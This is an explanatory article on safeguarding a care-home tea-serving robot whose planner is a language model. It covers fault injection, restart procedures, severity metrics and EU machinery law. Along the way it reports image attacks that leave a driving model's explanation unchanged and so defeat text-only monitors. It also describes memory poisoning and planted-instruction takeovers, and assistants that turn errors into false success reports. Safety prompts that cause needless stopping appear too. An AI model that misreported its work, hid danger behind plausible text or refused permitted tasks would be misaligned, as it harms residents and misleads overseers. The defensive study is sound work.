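With DeepThinkVLA, by contrast, TRUST raised the accuracy of the model's statements about whether the gripper held something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success went from 78.9% to 78.3% over 1,509 episodes. Without TRUST, when the reasoning chain contained an intention to grasp or release, the gripper's fingers moved accordingly 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise barely moved. Some of the cases with little movement may be harmless, since a closed gripper doesn't need to close again. The opposite movements are harder to explain as harmless. After a stated intention to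 release, the fingers closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%.

Karnik and colleagues also replaced DeepThinkVLA's entire reasoning chain. In 100 episodes, the model succeeded 86% of the time with its own chain, 89% with a correct one and 90% with gibberish, but these differences could all be due to chance. The text can affect the arm's movement, since the arm sometimes followed a swapped object name in the earlier experiment, but correcting the text doesn't reliably correct the movement.

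Alpamayo looks like a better candidate for a text monitor, because its reasoning does seem to influence its driving. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Same, Act Differently*, found that the influence is too loose for safety. Over 1,181 ordinary clips, the model gave only 258 distinct explanations. In 36.9% of clips, the same explanation also appeared in a clip with the opposite outcome (stopping instead of continuing, or the reverse). In 84.3% of clips, a language model that read only the explanations correctly predicted whether the car would stop. Always guessing "continue" would have been right in 75.5%.

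In 52.6% of 154 scenes, altering the camera images added a new collision to the planned path without changing a word of the explanation. The attack required full access to the model, and the researchers checked the planned paths against recorded traffic without simulating how other drivers would react, so the rate on a real road could be very different.

Even so, one such scene is enough to defeat a monitor that reads only the text, because the text is the same in the safe run and the dangerous one. Feng and colleagues conclude that monitors have to check the predicted action directly. The drinks robot's safety controller already does this for speed and distance, using the laser scanner. The reasoning chain is still useful for working out afterwards what went wrong.

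### When an error becomes a convincing account

When a planner crashes, someone might notice that its output is missing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) uses the term "fail-plausible" for failures in which the system instead turns an internal error into a coherent, believable and false account. Wu runs a personal assistant built from language models and scheduled programs. In one incident, a malformed character led a program to save error messages instead of research notes. A language model then summarised the errors as an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, an AI company, and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest.

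In another incident, the language model call for a weekly review failed. A fallback script that used no language model then assembled something that looked like a review and recorded that the model had worked.

Wu documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks. People found about 70% of them by reading the assistant's output, while thousands of automated tests kept passing during most of the incidents. Wu excluded failures that the tests caught early, so these results understate how well the tests worked. The study also covers only one system, and its owner classified the failures with help from an AI model, so the 70% figure may not apply to other systems.

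The same thing could easily happen in a care home. Suppose the gripper's force sensor returns an error code that ends up in the planner's input. The planner might then report "Tea delivered, Mrs Hall is comfortable" even if the cup is still in the gripper, because delivery reports usually end with a line like that.

A self-report is weak evidence of health because the component in doubt writes it. Suppose corruption affects one round in 100, and the planner reports "all well" in 99% of sound rounds and 90% of corrupted ones. After an "all well", the chance of corruption is

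(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.9%

which is hardly lower than the 1% before anyone asked. If an independent check gave a false "all well" in only 5% of corrupted rounds, the chance would fall to about 0.05%. For a delivery, that check might combine a scale under the tray, a force reading from the gripper and a carer's glance at the table.

Wu also recommends that an alarm never travel through the part that failed. The drinks robot's safety controller should therefore call the carer over its own radio link and send sensor readings with the call. Missing readings should not be treated as normal. In Wu's longest incident, which lasted 60 days, the operating system blocked the diagnostic tools, and the assistant recorded their blank output as normal.

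### How a restart repeats the failure

Turning the robot off and on again clears some corruption. It doesn't clear a false memory. Suppose a printed notice by the kettle says that Mr Ellis can now drink ordinary tea, and the planner saves this as a fact:

1. A carer orders tea for everyone in the lounge who can have it, and the planner includes Mr Ellis.
2. The robot reaches his chair, but the drinks compartment stays locked because he isn't on the nurses' list. The robot stops and calls for help.
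3. A carer restarts it. The restart deletes the plan and the reasoning chain but keeps the long-term memory.
4. The planner reads the same false fact and drives back to Mr Ellis.

By the third attempt, a busy carer might assume the lock is broken and open the compartment by hand.

The loop can also reinforce itself. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) explains that agents may save a harmful action as a successful experience if nothing penalises it. In experiments with planted experiences, *MemoryGraft* (2025) found that the agent's behaviour kept drifting across sessions until someone cleaned or rebuilt the memory.

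*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often poisoned memories survive and cause harm, using 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. The poisoned content stayed in memory in 84.2% of runs. In 50.3% of runs, it caused the intended harm in a later session, when an ordinary user made an innocent request.

Cleaning the memory was also difficult. The agents removed the poison in 86.3% of poisoned cases but kept every good memory in only 62.5%, and they did both in 56.1%. With the same memory system and model (GPT-5.5), the repair rate was 93% in one agent framework and 24% in another, so a designer has to test the exact combination of memory system, model and framework that the robot will use.

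These were software agents, and newer models may do better. But the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that persistent poisoning could make embodied agents repeat unsafe physical behaviour. Losing good memories would also matter in a care home, for example if the robot forgot an allergy. Facts like that belong in the nurses' records, which the planner can read but not change.

Restarting safely was a problem for robots long before language models. On 21 January 2004, NASA's Spirit rover stopped communicating normally from Mars. Reeves and Neilson's *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* describes how its software hit an error, reset itself, started the same faulty file system and hit the error again. The rover also failed to shut down at night, which drained its batteries.

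Engineers had made Spirit's software wait 15 minutes or an hour before each repeated reset, to leave time for a command from Earth. They broke the reset loop with a command, handled by the rover's hardware alone, that told the software to start without the file system. The setting was lost whenever the electronics lost power, so the team had to resend it each Martian day. The rover returned to normal operation two weeks after the first fault.

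The drinks robot needs a similar mode, in which it starts without its long-term memory and can only hold its position, move clear or call for help. A physical switch should select this mode, because a corrupted planner might fail to act on a spoken request. After two stops with the same cause, the robot should start in this mode automatically and stay in it until a technician has examined the robot.

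### A restart procedure

A restart begins only once the robot is in a safe state. Clearing the memory comes later, because doing it first would destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

1. Keep the evidence. The safety controller copies the images, reasoning chain, memory, commands and sensor readings to storage that the planner can't change.
2. Clear the working text and restart the model's software. Restore long-term memory from a copy that predates the corruption.
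3. Read the scene again, starting with whether the gripper holds anything and whether anyone is within reach.
4. Get new authority from a person, who sees what caused the stop and confirms a new mission.
5. Resume at 0.2 m/s with an empty gripper, and restore the other permissions gradually.

A restart has to delete the working text because telling a model about its mistake may not be enough. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that some models reasoned worse with a faulty draft in their input, even after correctly labelling it wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, although models that reason at length before answering resisted the effect.

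The text can still affect decisions after it is deleted. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that numerical state left on the server changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the request no longer contained the deleted text. Step 2 therefore includes restarting the model's software.

It is harder to decide what to do with long-term memory. *SafeHarness* (2026) saves the memory along with the rest of the agent's state and restores the most recent copy after an attack. But if the false fact about Mr Ellis entered the memory on Monday and the robot stopped on Wednesday, Tuesday's copy contains it too. Wiping the whole memory can also remove records that help the robot recover from mistakes. In the robot logs from *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a model that recorded a failed grasp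 could reopen the gripper and try again, while the version without memory could stay stuck until time ran out.

A reasonable compromise is to sort memories by origin. The robot keeps those that came from nurses' records or its own position sensors, and a person reviews those from text in the scene. *Forget to Improve* (2026) found that taking origin into account cut the success rate of planted memories from about 80% to zero, though attackers who forged the origin recovered some of that success. Judging memories by how credible they sound is less reliable. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows that an agent can come to trust a planted memory just because it sounds confident.

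The robot has to observe the scene again after a restart because restoring its software doesn't undo changes in the room. *ACRFence* (2026) lists agent frameworks that repeat actions when they resume from a saved state. Suppose the robot put Mrs Hall's tea on the table just before it stopped, but the saved state is from a minute earlier. That state would show the cup still in the gripper, and the robot might knock over the real cup while trying to deliver it again. *Uni-LaViRA* (2026), a robot navigation system, avoids a similar mistake by planning its way back on the current map instead of relying on its earlier picture of the building.

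The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that recovery can restore a permission that someone has revoked. It found any kind of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. If a carer cancelled a delivery after the last save, a robot restored from that save could still make it. Stopping the robot should therefore cancel its signed mission. The carer should then use the sensor readings and the rejected plan to decide whether to issue a new one, since the planner's own summary could be wrong but plausible.

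*SafeHarness* restores permissions one level at a time, for example after five steps without a violation. Five steps are weak evidence of recovery, because a planner that misbehaves in 10% of steps would still pass 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Requiring thirty steps would reduce this to about 4%, but corruption that depends on a particular cue could go undetected for any number of steps if the cue doesn't appear. The drinks robot should therefore repeat the phase in which it failed, with an empty cup and a carer watching, before it carries hot drinks again.

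### Recovery methods that researchers have tested

Most tested recovery methods deal with clumsy movement rather than corruption. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, trained a small detector to estimate from a VLA's internal state whether the current attempt will fail. If failure looks likely, a controller pauses the VLA, moves the arm back along its recent path and lets the same model try again.

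| Model | Success on long tasks without → with backtracking | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% → 68.4% | 19.0% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% → 96.3% | 30.3% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% → 92.4% | 48.2% |

False alarms limit the benefit of automatic retries when a robot already works well. On one set of shorter tasks, π0.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time. Fixing every failure would raise that rate by 0.8 percentage points, while spoiling 1% of the successes would lower it by 0.99. An automatic retry should therefore require stronger evidence than a protective stop, where a false alarm causes only a delay.

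All of these results come from simulation, and the method would need a change before a robot could use it to carry tea. On the main benchmark, it replays the gripper's commands in reverse along with the arm's movements, so retracing past the point where the robot picked something up opens the gripper. With a hot cup, the controller should retrace only the arm's movements and keep the gripper closed. Backtracking also leaves objects where they are. *CycleVLA* (2026), which reverses the arm's movements in a similar way, relies on the model to observe the scene again before retrying.

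*Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates images of a task's milestones in advance. After something goes wrong, it picks one of these images as a goal and steers the robot back towards it. In simulated tasks with deliberate failures, this raised the success rate from 56.3% to 74.0%. The researchers timed each recovery to match the failure they had introduced, so the result doesn't account for the difficulty of detecting failures.

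Both methods return control to a model with the same instruction. That makes sense after a missed grasp, when the goal was right but the arm was in the wrong place. If the instruction is wrong, or the memory behind it is false, the robot will retry the wrong task, and better recovery makes it more likely to complete that task.

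## Testing the design and counting dangerous failures

The drinks robot now has safe exits, a safety controller, gates, a monitor and a restart procedure. Each may work alone but fail in combination with the others, for example if a gate rejects a step while the cup is above Mrs Hall. To find such failures before they harm a resident, testers use fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt the robot's reasoning and record what the robot does.

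### Start with undisturbed runs

Testers first need to know how often the robot does something unsafe when nothing is wrong. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked every episode of two standard simulated benchmarks against a set of safety limits, without changing the tasks or injecting disruptions. On the tabletop benchmark, LIBERO, 15 of the 18 robot-control models had average success rates above 90%, but those 15 still broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of episodes.

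A model broke a limit if, for example, it pressed on something with more than 200 newtons, moved a bystander object by more than 5 mm, or tilted a carried object by more than 15°. MolmoAct2 had the highest success rate, at 97.9%, but was unsafe in 19.1% of episodes. In the kitchen benchmark, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had a success rate of 81.9% and GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 had one of 43.1%, but the two were safe about equally often, in 50.1% and 52.0% of episodes.

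"Unsafe" is broad here, since it includes nudging a salt shaker by 6 mm. The scenes contained no people. In one kitchen task, every successful episode of every model broke a limit, which may mean that the limit doesn't suit the task. The results are better evidence of careless handling than of danger to people. But careless handling matters for a robot carrying tea, because in a cup with a radius of 4 cm, a 15° tilt raises the tea by about 1.1 cm on one side, enough to spill it if the cup is filled to 1 cm below the rim.

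Testers should therefore run the drinks round many times without a disruption and apply the same limits. Otherwise they might blame corrupted reasoning for spills that happen anyway.

### Choosing what to inject and when

The list of disruptions should cover every entry point, with both broken input and believable falsehoods. A missing request or a silent microphone only leaves the robot idle, so this list has ten disruptions instead of twelve:

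| Entry point | Broken or missing | Believable but false |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | | The request names Mr Ellis instead of Mrs Hall |
| Camera | The image goes black | A folded blanket looks like a table |
| Microphone | | Someone shouts a false warning |
| Memory | The file is unreadable | The side table is in its old place |
| Reasoning chain | The text is gibberish | The text records the tea as cold |
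| Plan text | A step has no target | "Let go" comes before "put the cup on the table" |

Testers inject each of the 10 faults in all five phases of the round: parked at the counter, driving, with the cup above the resident, with the cup on the table but the gripper still closed, and crossing a fire exit. Running each combination four times gives 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 runs. Testers should do the first runs in simulation. On the real robot, they can use cold water and a mannequin.

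The timing of a disturbance within a phase also matters. *Imagining Recovery* (2026), which tests how robots recover from disturbances, injects them 30%, 55% or 75% of the way through a phase. It sets the length of each phase from 20 undisturbed runs per task. In one test, the gripper opens while the arm is carrying something. On the drinks round, a disturbance 30% of the way through the reach might happen while the cup is over the floor, and one at 75% while it is over someone's lap.

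An injection can also fail to take effect. Joy requested position readings up to 1.5 seconds old, but the simulator had stored only half a second of history, so all three severity settings delivered the same delay. Testers should check the log to confirm that the planner received the corrupted input. If it didn't, the run is invalid. Counting it as "unaffected" would make the robot look more robust than it is, and dropping it without a record would hide how much of the test failed.

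### Labelling each run

The log should hold the time of the injection, the planner's inputs and commands, the joint positions, the grip force, the scanner distances and every alarm. Testers then label the run by rules they wrote beforehand:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | The robot completes the authorised task safely | Mrs Hall's tea reaches the side table |
| Benign stall | The robot stops making progress but is in a safe state | It waits at the counter with an empty gripper |
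| Harmless error | It does the wrong thing without creating a hazard | It fetches an empty mug |
| Harmful stall | It stops in a hazardous state | It freezes with the cup above the mannequin |
| Harmful action | It creates a hazard by moving or letting go | It opens the gripper above the mannequin |

A mannequin can't be injured, so a run counts as "harmful" if the robot reached one of the hazards from the earlier analysis, even if nothing spilled. Every run except an unaffected one is also labeled detected or undetected. A problem that only a tester notices counts as undetected.

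A run's worst event determines its label. Many benchmarks check only the final result, so they miss what happened during the run. According to *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), a robot slicing vegetables in one large household benchmark loses no points for dropping the knife on the floor. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) reports a set of 40 simulated runs with planted instructions, and the agent resisted in none of them. The attacker took over the agent completely in 34 runs, and one run ended in denial of service. In the other five, the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's, so a test that checked only the user's task would have passed them.

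Using an AI model to apply the labels saves time but adds errors. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how coding agents test programs on robots, cites a benchmark in which the best of 13 automatic judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the judge labeled correctly. A judge that correctly labeled 77% of harmful runs and 77% of harmless runs would flag about 62 of 200 runs if 30 were harmful (0.77 × 30 + 0.23 × 170), and 46 if none were. People should check every run that the judge flags and a random sample of the rest.

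### What EAST found

In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) did this kind of testing on a large scale. They used digital twins, detailed simulations of physical systems, to test two robot-control models, ACT and RDT. The six tasks included hammering a block, opening a microwave and passing a block from one arm to the other.

To build a fault model, they collected 107 entries on failures from 15 papers and kept the 81 that documented a safety consequence or a safety condition they could check. They sorted these into six kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as collisions and dropped objects, plus a label for hazardous contexts. They then wrote eight faults that could produce such behaviour:

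| Where the fault acts | What it does |
|---|---|
| Camera image | Hides the target object |
| Instruction | Deletes the target, or swaps the roles of two objects or arms |
| Scene | Moves an object, or changes its friction |
| Action | Overrides a gripper command |
| Timing | Delays one arm, or makes it let go before the other arm is ready |

For every run, the researchers checked that the fault had taken effect and, separately, that the robot had encountered the resulting hazard. For instance, a robot that stops before a handover never encounters the handover fault.

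The first experiment tested eight faults in 200 runs each. Of the 1,600 runs, 699 (43.7%) were unsafe. In another 531, the robot encountered the hazard without breaking a safety rule, and in the remaining 370 it only failed the task. All 200 runs with the early-release fault were unsafe. Excluding them lowers the unsafe rate to 35.6% (499 of 1,400), so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of faults.

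Five of the other faults had 67 or 68 unsafe runs each, which is oddly uniform for faults that ranged from deleting words in an instruction to delaying an arm. Perhaps the models handled objects carelessly whatever the fault was, as in SafeVLA-Bench. Tian and colleagues report no safety failures in 600 undisturbed runs, but this doesn't settle the question. A run counts as a safety failure only if the robot was exposed to the hazard under test, so undisturbed runs may have been unable to count as failures.

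A later experiment produced 515 valid runs, of which 182 were unsafe. In 82 runs, the robot broke a safety rule but still completed its task. In one of these, the fault changed "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot released an object in the wrong place but eventually met the original goal.

EAST's systematic selection tested all 74 possible combinations of task, model and fault in each of five repetitions, and got valid results for 63 of them. Choosing valid faults at random covered only 59 to 63 combinations per repetition, but it found 39 distinct patterns of failure, compared with 27 for systematic selection. Testers of the drinks robot could reasonably do both, testing the full list first and then using some of their test runs for random combinations.

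They would also have to add their own faults, because EAST has none for memory, reasoning chains or plan text. ACT doesn't take an instruction. All the results come from simulation.

### Counting harm in 200 runs

Suppose that 30 of the drinks robot's 200 disrupted runs are harmful. The observed proportion is p = 30 / 200 = 15%, but another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval, which Fan and colleagues also use, gives a range of plausible true proportions:

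(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 10.7% to 20.6%.

The engineers then redesign the robot, and none of the next 200 runs is harmful. The true proportion of harmful runs could still be above zero. If it were 1.5%, the robot would complete 200 runs without harm about 5% of the time, since 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The test therefore rules out proportions above roughly 1.5%, with 95% confidence. When no run is harmful, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without harm.

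Both calculations assume that the runs are independent, but repeats of the same disruption may not be independent. Tian and colleagues reran eight cases ten times each with different random seeds, and all 80 reruns showed the same safety-relevant behaviour. If the drinks robot is that consistent, four repeats provide little more information than one, and the 200 runs provide an amount of evidence closer to that of 50 independent runs. If none of 50 independent runs caused harm, the true proportion of harmful runs could still be as high as about 5.8%. Changing the lighting, the wording and the position of the chair between repeats makes each one more informative.

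### Weighting by severity and likelihood

A plain count treats a scald and a blocked corridor alike. Suppose the drink landed on the mannequin in five of the 30 harmful runs, and the other 25 were less serious. If a spill on a person scores 10 points and any other harmful outcome scores 1, two possible redesigns change places:

| Design | Spills on a person | Other harmful outcomes | Harmful share of 200 runs | Severity points |
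|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 25 | 15% | 75 |
| Fixes 20 lesser outcomes | 5 | 5 | 5% | 55 |
| Fixes every spill on a person | 0 | 25 | 12.5% | 25 |

The weight of 10 is a judgement, so the report should print the raw counts next to the score. Fan and colleagues tie their severity index to physical measurements instead. The index is 0 up to the safety limit and rises to 1 at a value they consider severe. A carried object has a tilt limit of 15° and a severe value of 30°, so a tilt of 21° scores (21 − 15) / (30 − 15) = 0.4. Each episode gets the score of its worst violation. In the kitchen benchmark, π0 had the worst average severity, although it had the fewest successful but unsafe episodes, partly because it seldom succeeded.

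Likelihood can change the result even more. The phase with the cup above the resident takes up a fifth of the test runs but only 2% of a real round. Suppose 18 of its 40 runs were harmful (45%), compared with 12 of the other 160 (7.5%). The same 200 runs then support very different figures:

| How the disruption is timed | Calculation | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| The test gives each phase equal weight | 30 / 200 | 15% |
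| An accident strikes at a random moment | 0.02 × 45% + 0.98 × 7.5% | 8.25% |
| An attacker waits until the cup is above the resident | 18 / 40 | 45% |
| The attacker also picks the most effective disruption | 4 / 4 | 100% |

The last row rests on four runs, so by the Wilson formula the true proportion could be as low as 51%. Picking the worst of 50 combinations after seeing the results also somewhat exaggerates the observed proportion. Testers should rerun that combination many times before deciding how bad it is.

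### Why an attack result is not a failure rate

Hardware failure rates are measured per hour, so none of these percentages is a failure rate in that sense. To convert them to hourly rates, an engineer has to know how often disruptions occur. Service records may show this for accidental disruptions. If accidental disruptions happen once every 500 hours and 8.25% of them end in harm, the robot causes harm about once every 6,000 hours.

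Such a calculation doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker might never try or might try 50 times in an afternoon. Averaging over different attacks is also misleading, because an attacker will repeat whatever works. If nine disruptions do nothing and the tenth always causes a spill, the average spill rate is 10%, but an attacker will use the tenth and cause a spill every time.

Accident results and attack results therefore belong in separate tables. For attacks, the useful details are the worst case testers found, the effort they spent looking for it, such as the number of attempts, and how much they knew about the design.

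### The problem of rewarding needless stops

A robot that never leaves the counter gets a perfect score on a test that counts only harm. The safe failure fraction, the share of a part's failures that are safe or detected, has a similar weakness. Lundteigen and Rausand (2006) pointed out in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* that a manufacturer can raise the fraction by increasing the number of safe failures.

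The 2010 "no effect" category closed only part of the loophole, because needless stops still count as safe failures. O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508* gives the "spurious trip" as its example of a safe failure. If a design change added 1,000 needless stops per billion hours to the part from the first section, its safe failure fraction would rise from 80% to 90%, as it did with the extra circuitry.

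Lundteigen and Rausand note that needless stops can cause wear, create hazards while people restore the system, and reduce confidence in alarms. They suggested dividing only the dangerous detected failures by the total number of failures. Extra stops would then lower the part's score, from 30% (300 of 1,000 failures) to 15% (300 of 2,000). In *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* (2009), they went further and called the safe failure fraction "an unnecessary concept". They accepted that redundancy rules may be needed to compensate for systematic failures, but did not accept that this fraction should determine those rules.

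The fraction is meant to favour parts that stop or raise an alarm over parts that fail silently, which is sensible. The standard has kept it so far despite the criticism. The 2010 edition offers a route that doesn't use it for parts with good field data, and IEC (2026) adds a "diagnostic safe failure fraction" to the definitions in the third edition.

For a robot, the remedy is to report harm, safe completion and stalls together. Here are three versions of the drinks robot:

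| Result | Original | Careful redesign | Stops for almost everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed safely, of 200 disrupted runs | 96 | 110 | 10 |
| Benign stalls | 60 | 78 | 190 |
| Harmless errors | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Harmful stalls and actions | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless share of all failures | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Needless stops in 100 ordinary rounds | 3 | 4 | 70 |

The harmless share can't distinguish the last two designs, but a carer could do so within a day.

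Researchers have seen the same trade-off in language models. In *ResponsibleRobotBench*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) added safety prompts to four simulated tasks that a robot could complete safely. With GPT-4o, the share of runs that ended safely rose by 7 percentage points, but the share that also completed the task fell by 38 points. Runs that were safe but unfinished rose from 7% to 52%. With Qwen 7B, a much smaller model, the same kind of prompt raised safe completion from 19% to 47%. A safety score alone would have shown an improvement for both models. Because these models are old and the benchmark judges safety by the final state, the exact numbers matter less than the practice of reporting safe completions separately from safe but unfinished runs.

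### Signs of a weak test

An assessor who receives a good result should look for these problems:

- **Every run has a clean start.** Joy's corrupted plans, for example, all failed before the arm moved. A test of the drinks robot needs disruptions that arrive while the cup is in the air.
- **The score depends on text.** In one cutting task, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini recognised the hazard to a person in all 100 runs. It never asked for help, and all 100 ended unsafe.
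- **There are no physical runs.** Simulated contact forces can be inaccurate, and Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to a real robot. Even a small physical test helps. Fan and colleagues found four unsafe runs among 26 successful ones on a real arm, which is enough to show that the problem isn't confined to simulation but too few to give a precise rate.
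- **Every protection works throughout.** Testers should also crash a gate, freeze the scanner and cut the network, then inject the disruptions again. Otherwise nobody knows whether the gates fail closed.
- **The attacker doesn't know the design.** An attacker who adapted to the name-swap monitor reduced it to guesswork. At least one team of testers should have the rules, thresholds and source code, and enough time to use them.
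- **The results predate the current software.** A new model can respond differently to every disruption on the list. Gao and colleagues make a related point about a planner with a statistical guarantee, which needs fresh validation when conditions shift. The worst cases from earlier tests are a good place to start after each update.

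## Meeting standards and law

A manufacturer has to show that the drinks robot complies with machinery law before selling it in the EU. From 20 January 2027, that law will be the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006. Robots already on the market under the directive can stay on sale. The Regulation has requirements on tampering and on machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, though it doesn't mention language models.

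### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Annex III of the Regulation lists the essential health and safety requirements. These are the ones that matter most for a robot with a planner:

| Requirement | What an assessor could ask for on the drinks robot |
|---|---|
| Connecting another device must not create a hazard | Tests with an unknown device on every port and radio link |
| The manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on, and protect them from accidental or intentional corruption | A list that includes the speed limits, scanner zones, stored safe exits and nurses' records |
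| The machine must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration | A log that the planner can't edit |
| The control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard | Results of attacks on every entry point |
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard | Proof that the planner can't save a false joint limit |
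| A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space | A written definition of both, and the mechanism that enforces each |
| Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command | A test in which the planner keeps sending commands during a stop |
| Nothing the machine holds may fall | A test of the gripper when the power fails |

The last two requirements can conflict when the cup is above Mrs Hall. The Regulation requires a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop, which seems to allow the arm to retrace its path first. An assessor will probably want the risk assessment to define that movement as part of the stop and explain why freezing would be worse.

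The requirements on corruption may not cover a printed note by the kettle that misleads a robot. They cover connected devices, hardware that carries signals, software and data, and the note needn't alter any of these or add an entry to the log of changes. The requirement on malicious attempts is broader because it covers external influences on the control system. It applies only to reasonably foreseeable attempts, but researchers have misled robots with printed signs often enough that a manufacturer would struggle to call a note unforeseeable.

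Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must also communicate what it is going to do and why. A planner can easily produce an explanation, but it may not match the movement, as with the driving model that produced the same explanation for safe and dangerous paths. The drinks robot should therefore announce the movement its controller is about to make, such as "reaching to your left", and treat the planner's reason as extra information.

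If the state of the art can't meet one of the Regulation's objectives, the manufacturer only has to come as close as possible. This allowance may cover a planner that no one can fully protect from misleading text. It is a weak defence for a robot that drives into someone too fast, because a simple controller can limit speed.

### When a learned component needs an outside assessor

The Regulation has stricter procedures for safety components and embedded machinery systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The manufacturer can't approve these alone and needs a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have authorised to assess such products.

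The Regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". A language model with fixed weights doesn't learn during a delivery, but if it has long-term memory, what it saves can change what it does days later. A cautious manufacturer would assume that a planner with such memory counts as self-evolving.

The stricter procedures apply only if the learned component ensures a safety function. On the drinks robot, the scanner and safety controller enforce the speed limit, so the procedures should not apply to the planner. They might apply to a model-based gate if the manufacturer presented it as the protection against scalds. The manufacturer therefore has a legal reason, as well as a technical one, not to count such a gate as a safety function.

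### Changes to the law in 2026

Until July 2026, the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation were both due to apply to AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The EU then changed the law so that most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will apply to machines through the Machinery Regulation. Those requirements address risks that include unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack. The European Commission has to add the requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028, according to the text reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

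A robot sold in 2027 may therefore have to meet the general requirements on control systems before the AI-specific ones exist. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the general requirements still apply in full, although no harmonised standards on AI are available under the Regulation yet. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially listed, is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In the meantime, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. It isn't clear how far the new requirements will apply to a planner that performs no safety function.

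CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) also asked the Commission to postpone those provisions until December 2027, when similar obligations under the Cyber Resilience Act take effect. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy on machinery compliance, the planned European standard on protection against corruption, prEN 50742, was running late. The July amendment did not change the starting date, which a Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the amendment gives as 20 January 2027. Manufacturers should therefore plan to meet the corruption requirements from that day, even if no harmonised standard is available.

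### Standards for robots and for AI

Manufacturers usually meet general legal requirements by following more detailed standards. ISO (2025) and ISO/IEC (2024) have published two of the most relevant documents, and committees are working on others:

| Document | Latest known status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | ISO published the current edition in February 2025 | Industrial robots |
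| ISO 13482, second edition | ISO had a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 | Service robots, except medical ones |
| ISO 25785-1 | ISO had a committee draft under consultation in June 2026 | Industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO and IEC published it in January 2024, as advice | AI and functional safety |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Comments on the ISO/IEC committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 | AI and functional safety, with requirements |

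None of these documents is specifically about language-model planners, and ISO 10218 doesn't cover the drinks robot. The standard is for workplaces that exclude the public, and ISO lists healthcare and service robots among the exclusions from Part 1. Part 1 has a clause on cybersecurity, limited to what affects robot safety, but no clause headed "artificial intelligence".

Its companion, Part 2, is still a useful benchmark. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reproduces some of Part 2's default reliability levels, which a designer can change after a fuller risk assessment. The default is SIL 2 for a protective stop and for a reduced-speed function, and SIL 1 for an emergency stop. Reduced speed means at most 0.25 m/s, so the drinks robot's 0.2 m/s would qualify. The standard also calls for a normal stop that doesn't unintentionally release the load, which matters when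 the robot is carrying hot tea.

The SIL 2 default is another reason not to put a language model in the stop. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that tables in IEC 61508 recommend against AI at SIL 2 or above, partly because AI can make software harder to predict, verify and test. The paper predates the standard's third edition, so an assessor should check the new tables.

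EU manufacturers can rely on ISO 10218 for now, because the EU listed it as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026. But the listing is under the old Machinery Directive, which expires in January 2027. Anyone selling an industrial robot after that should check whether the EU has also listed the standard under the new Machinery Regulation.

ISO 13482 is the standard that most closely fits the drinks robot. Its new edition will cover physical contact between robots and people and add information on functional safety. Designers of a walking robot for the same care home would also have to use ISO 13482, because the draft of ISO 25785-1 covers only industrial sites. That draft identifies the main difficulty with robots like Digit: they can become unstable without power.

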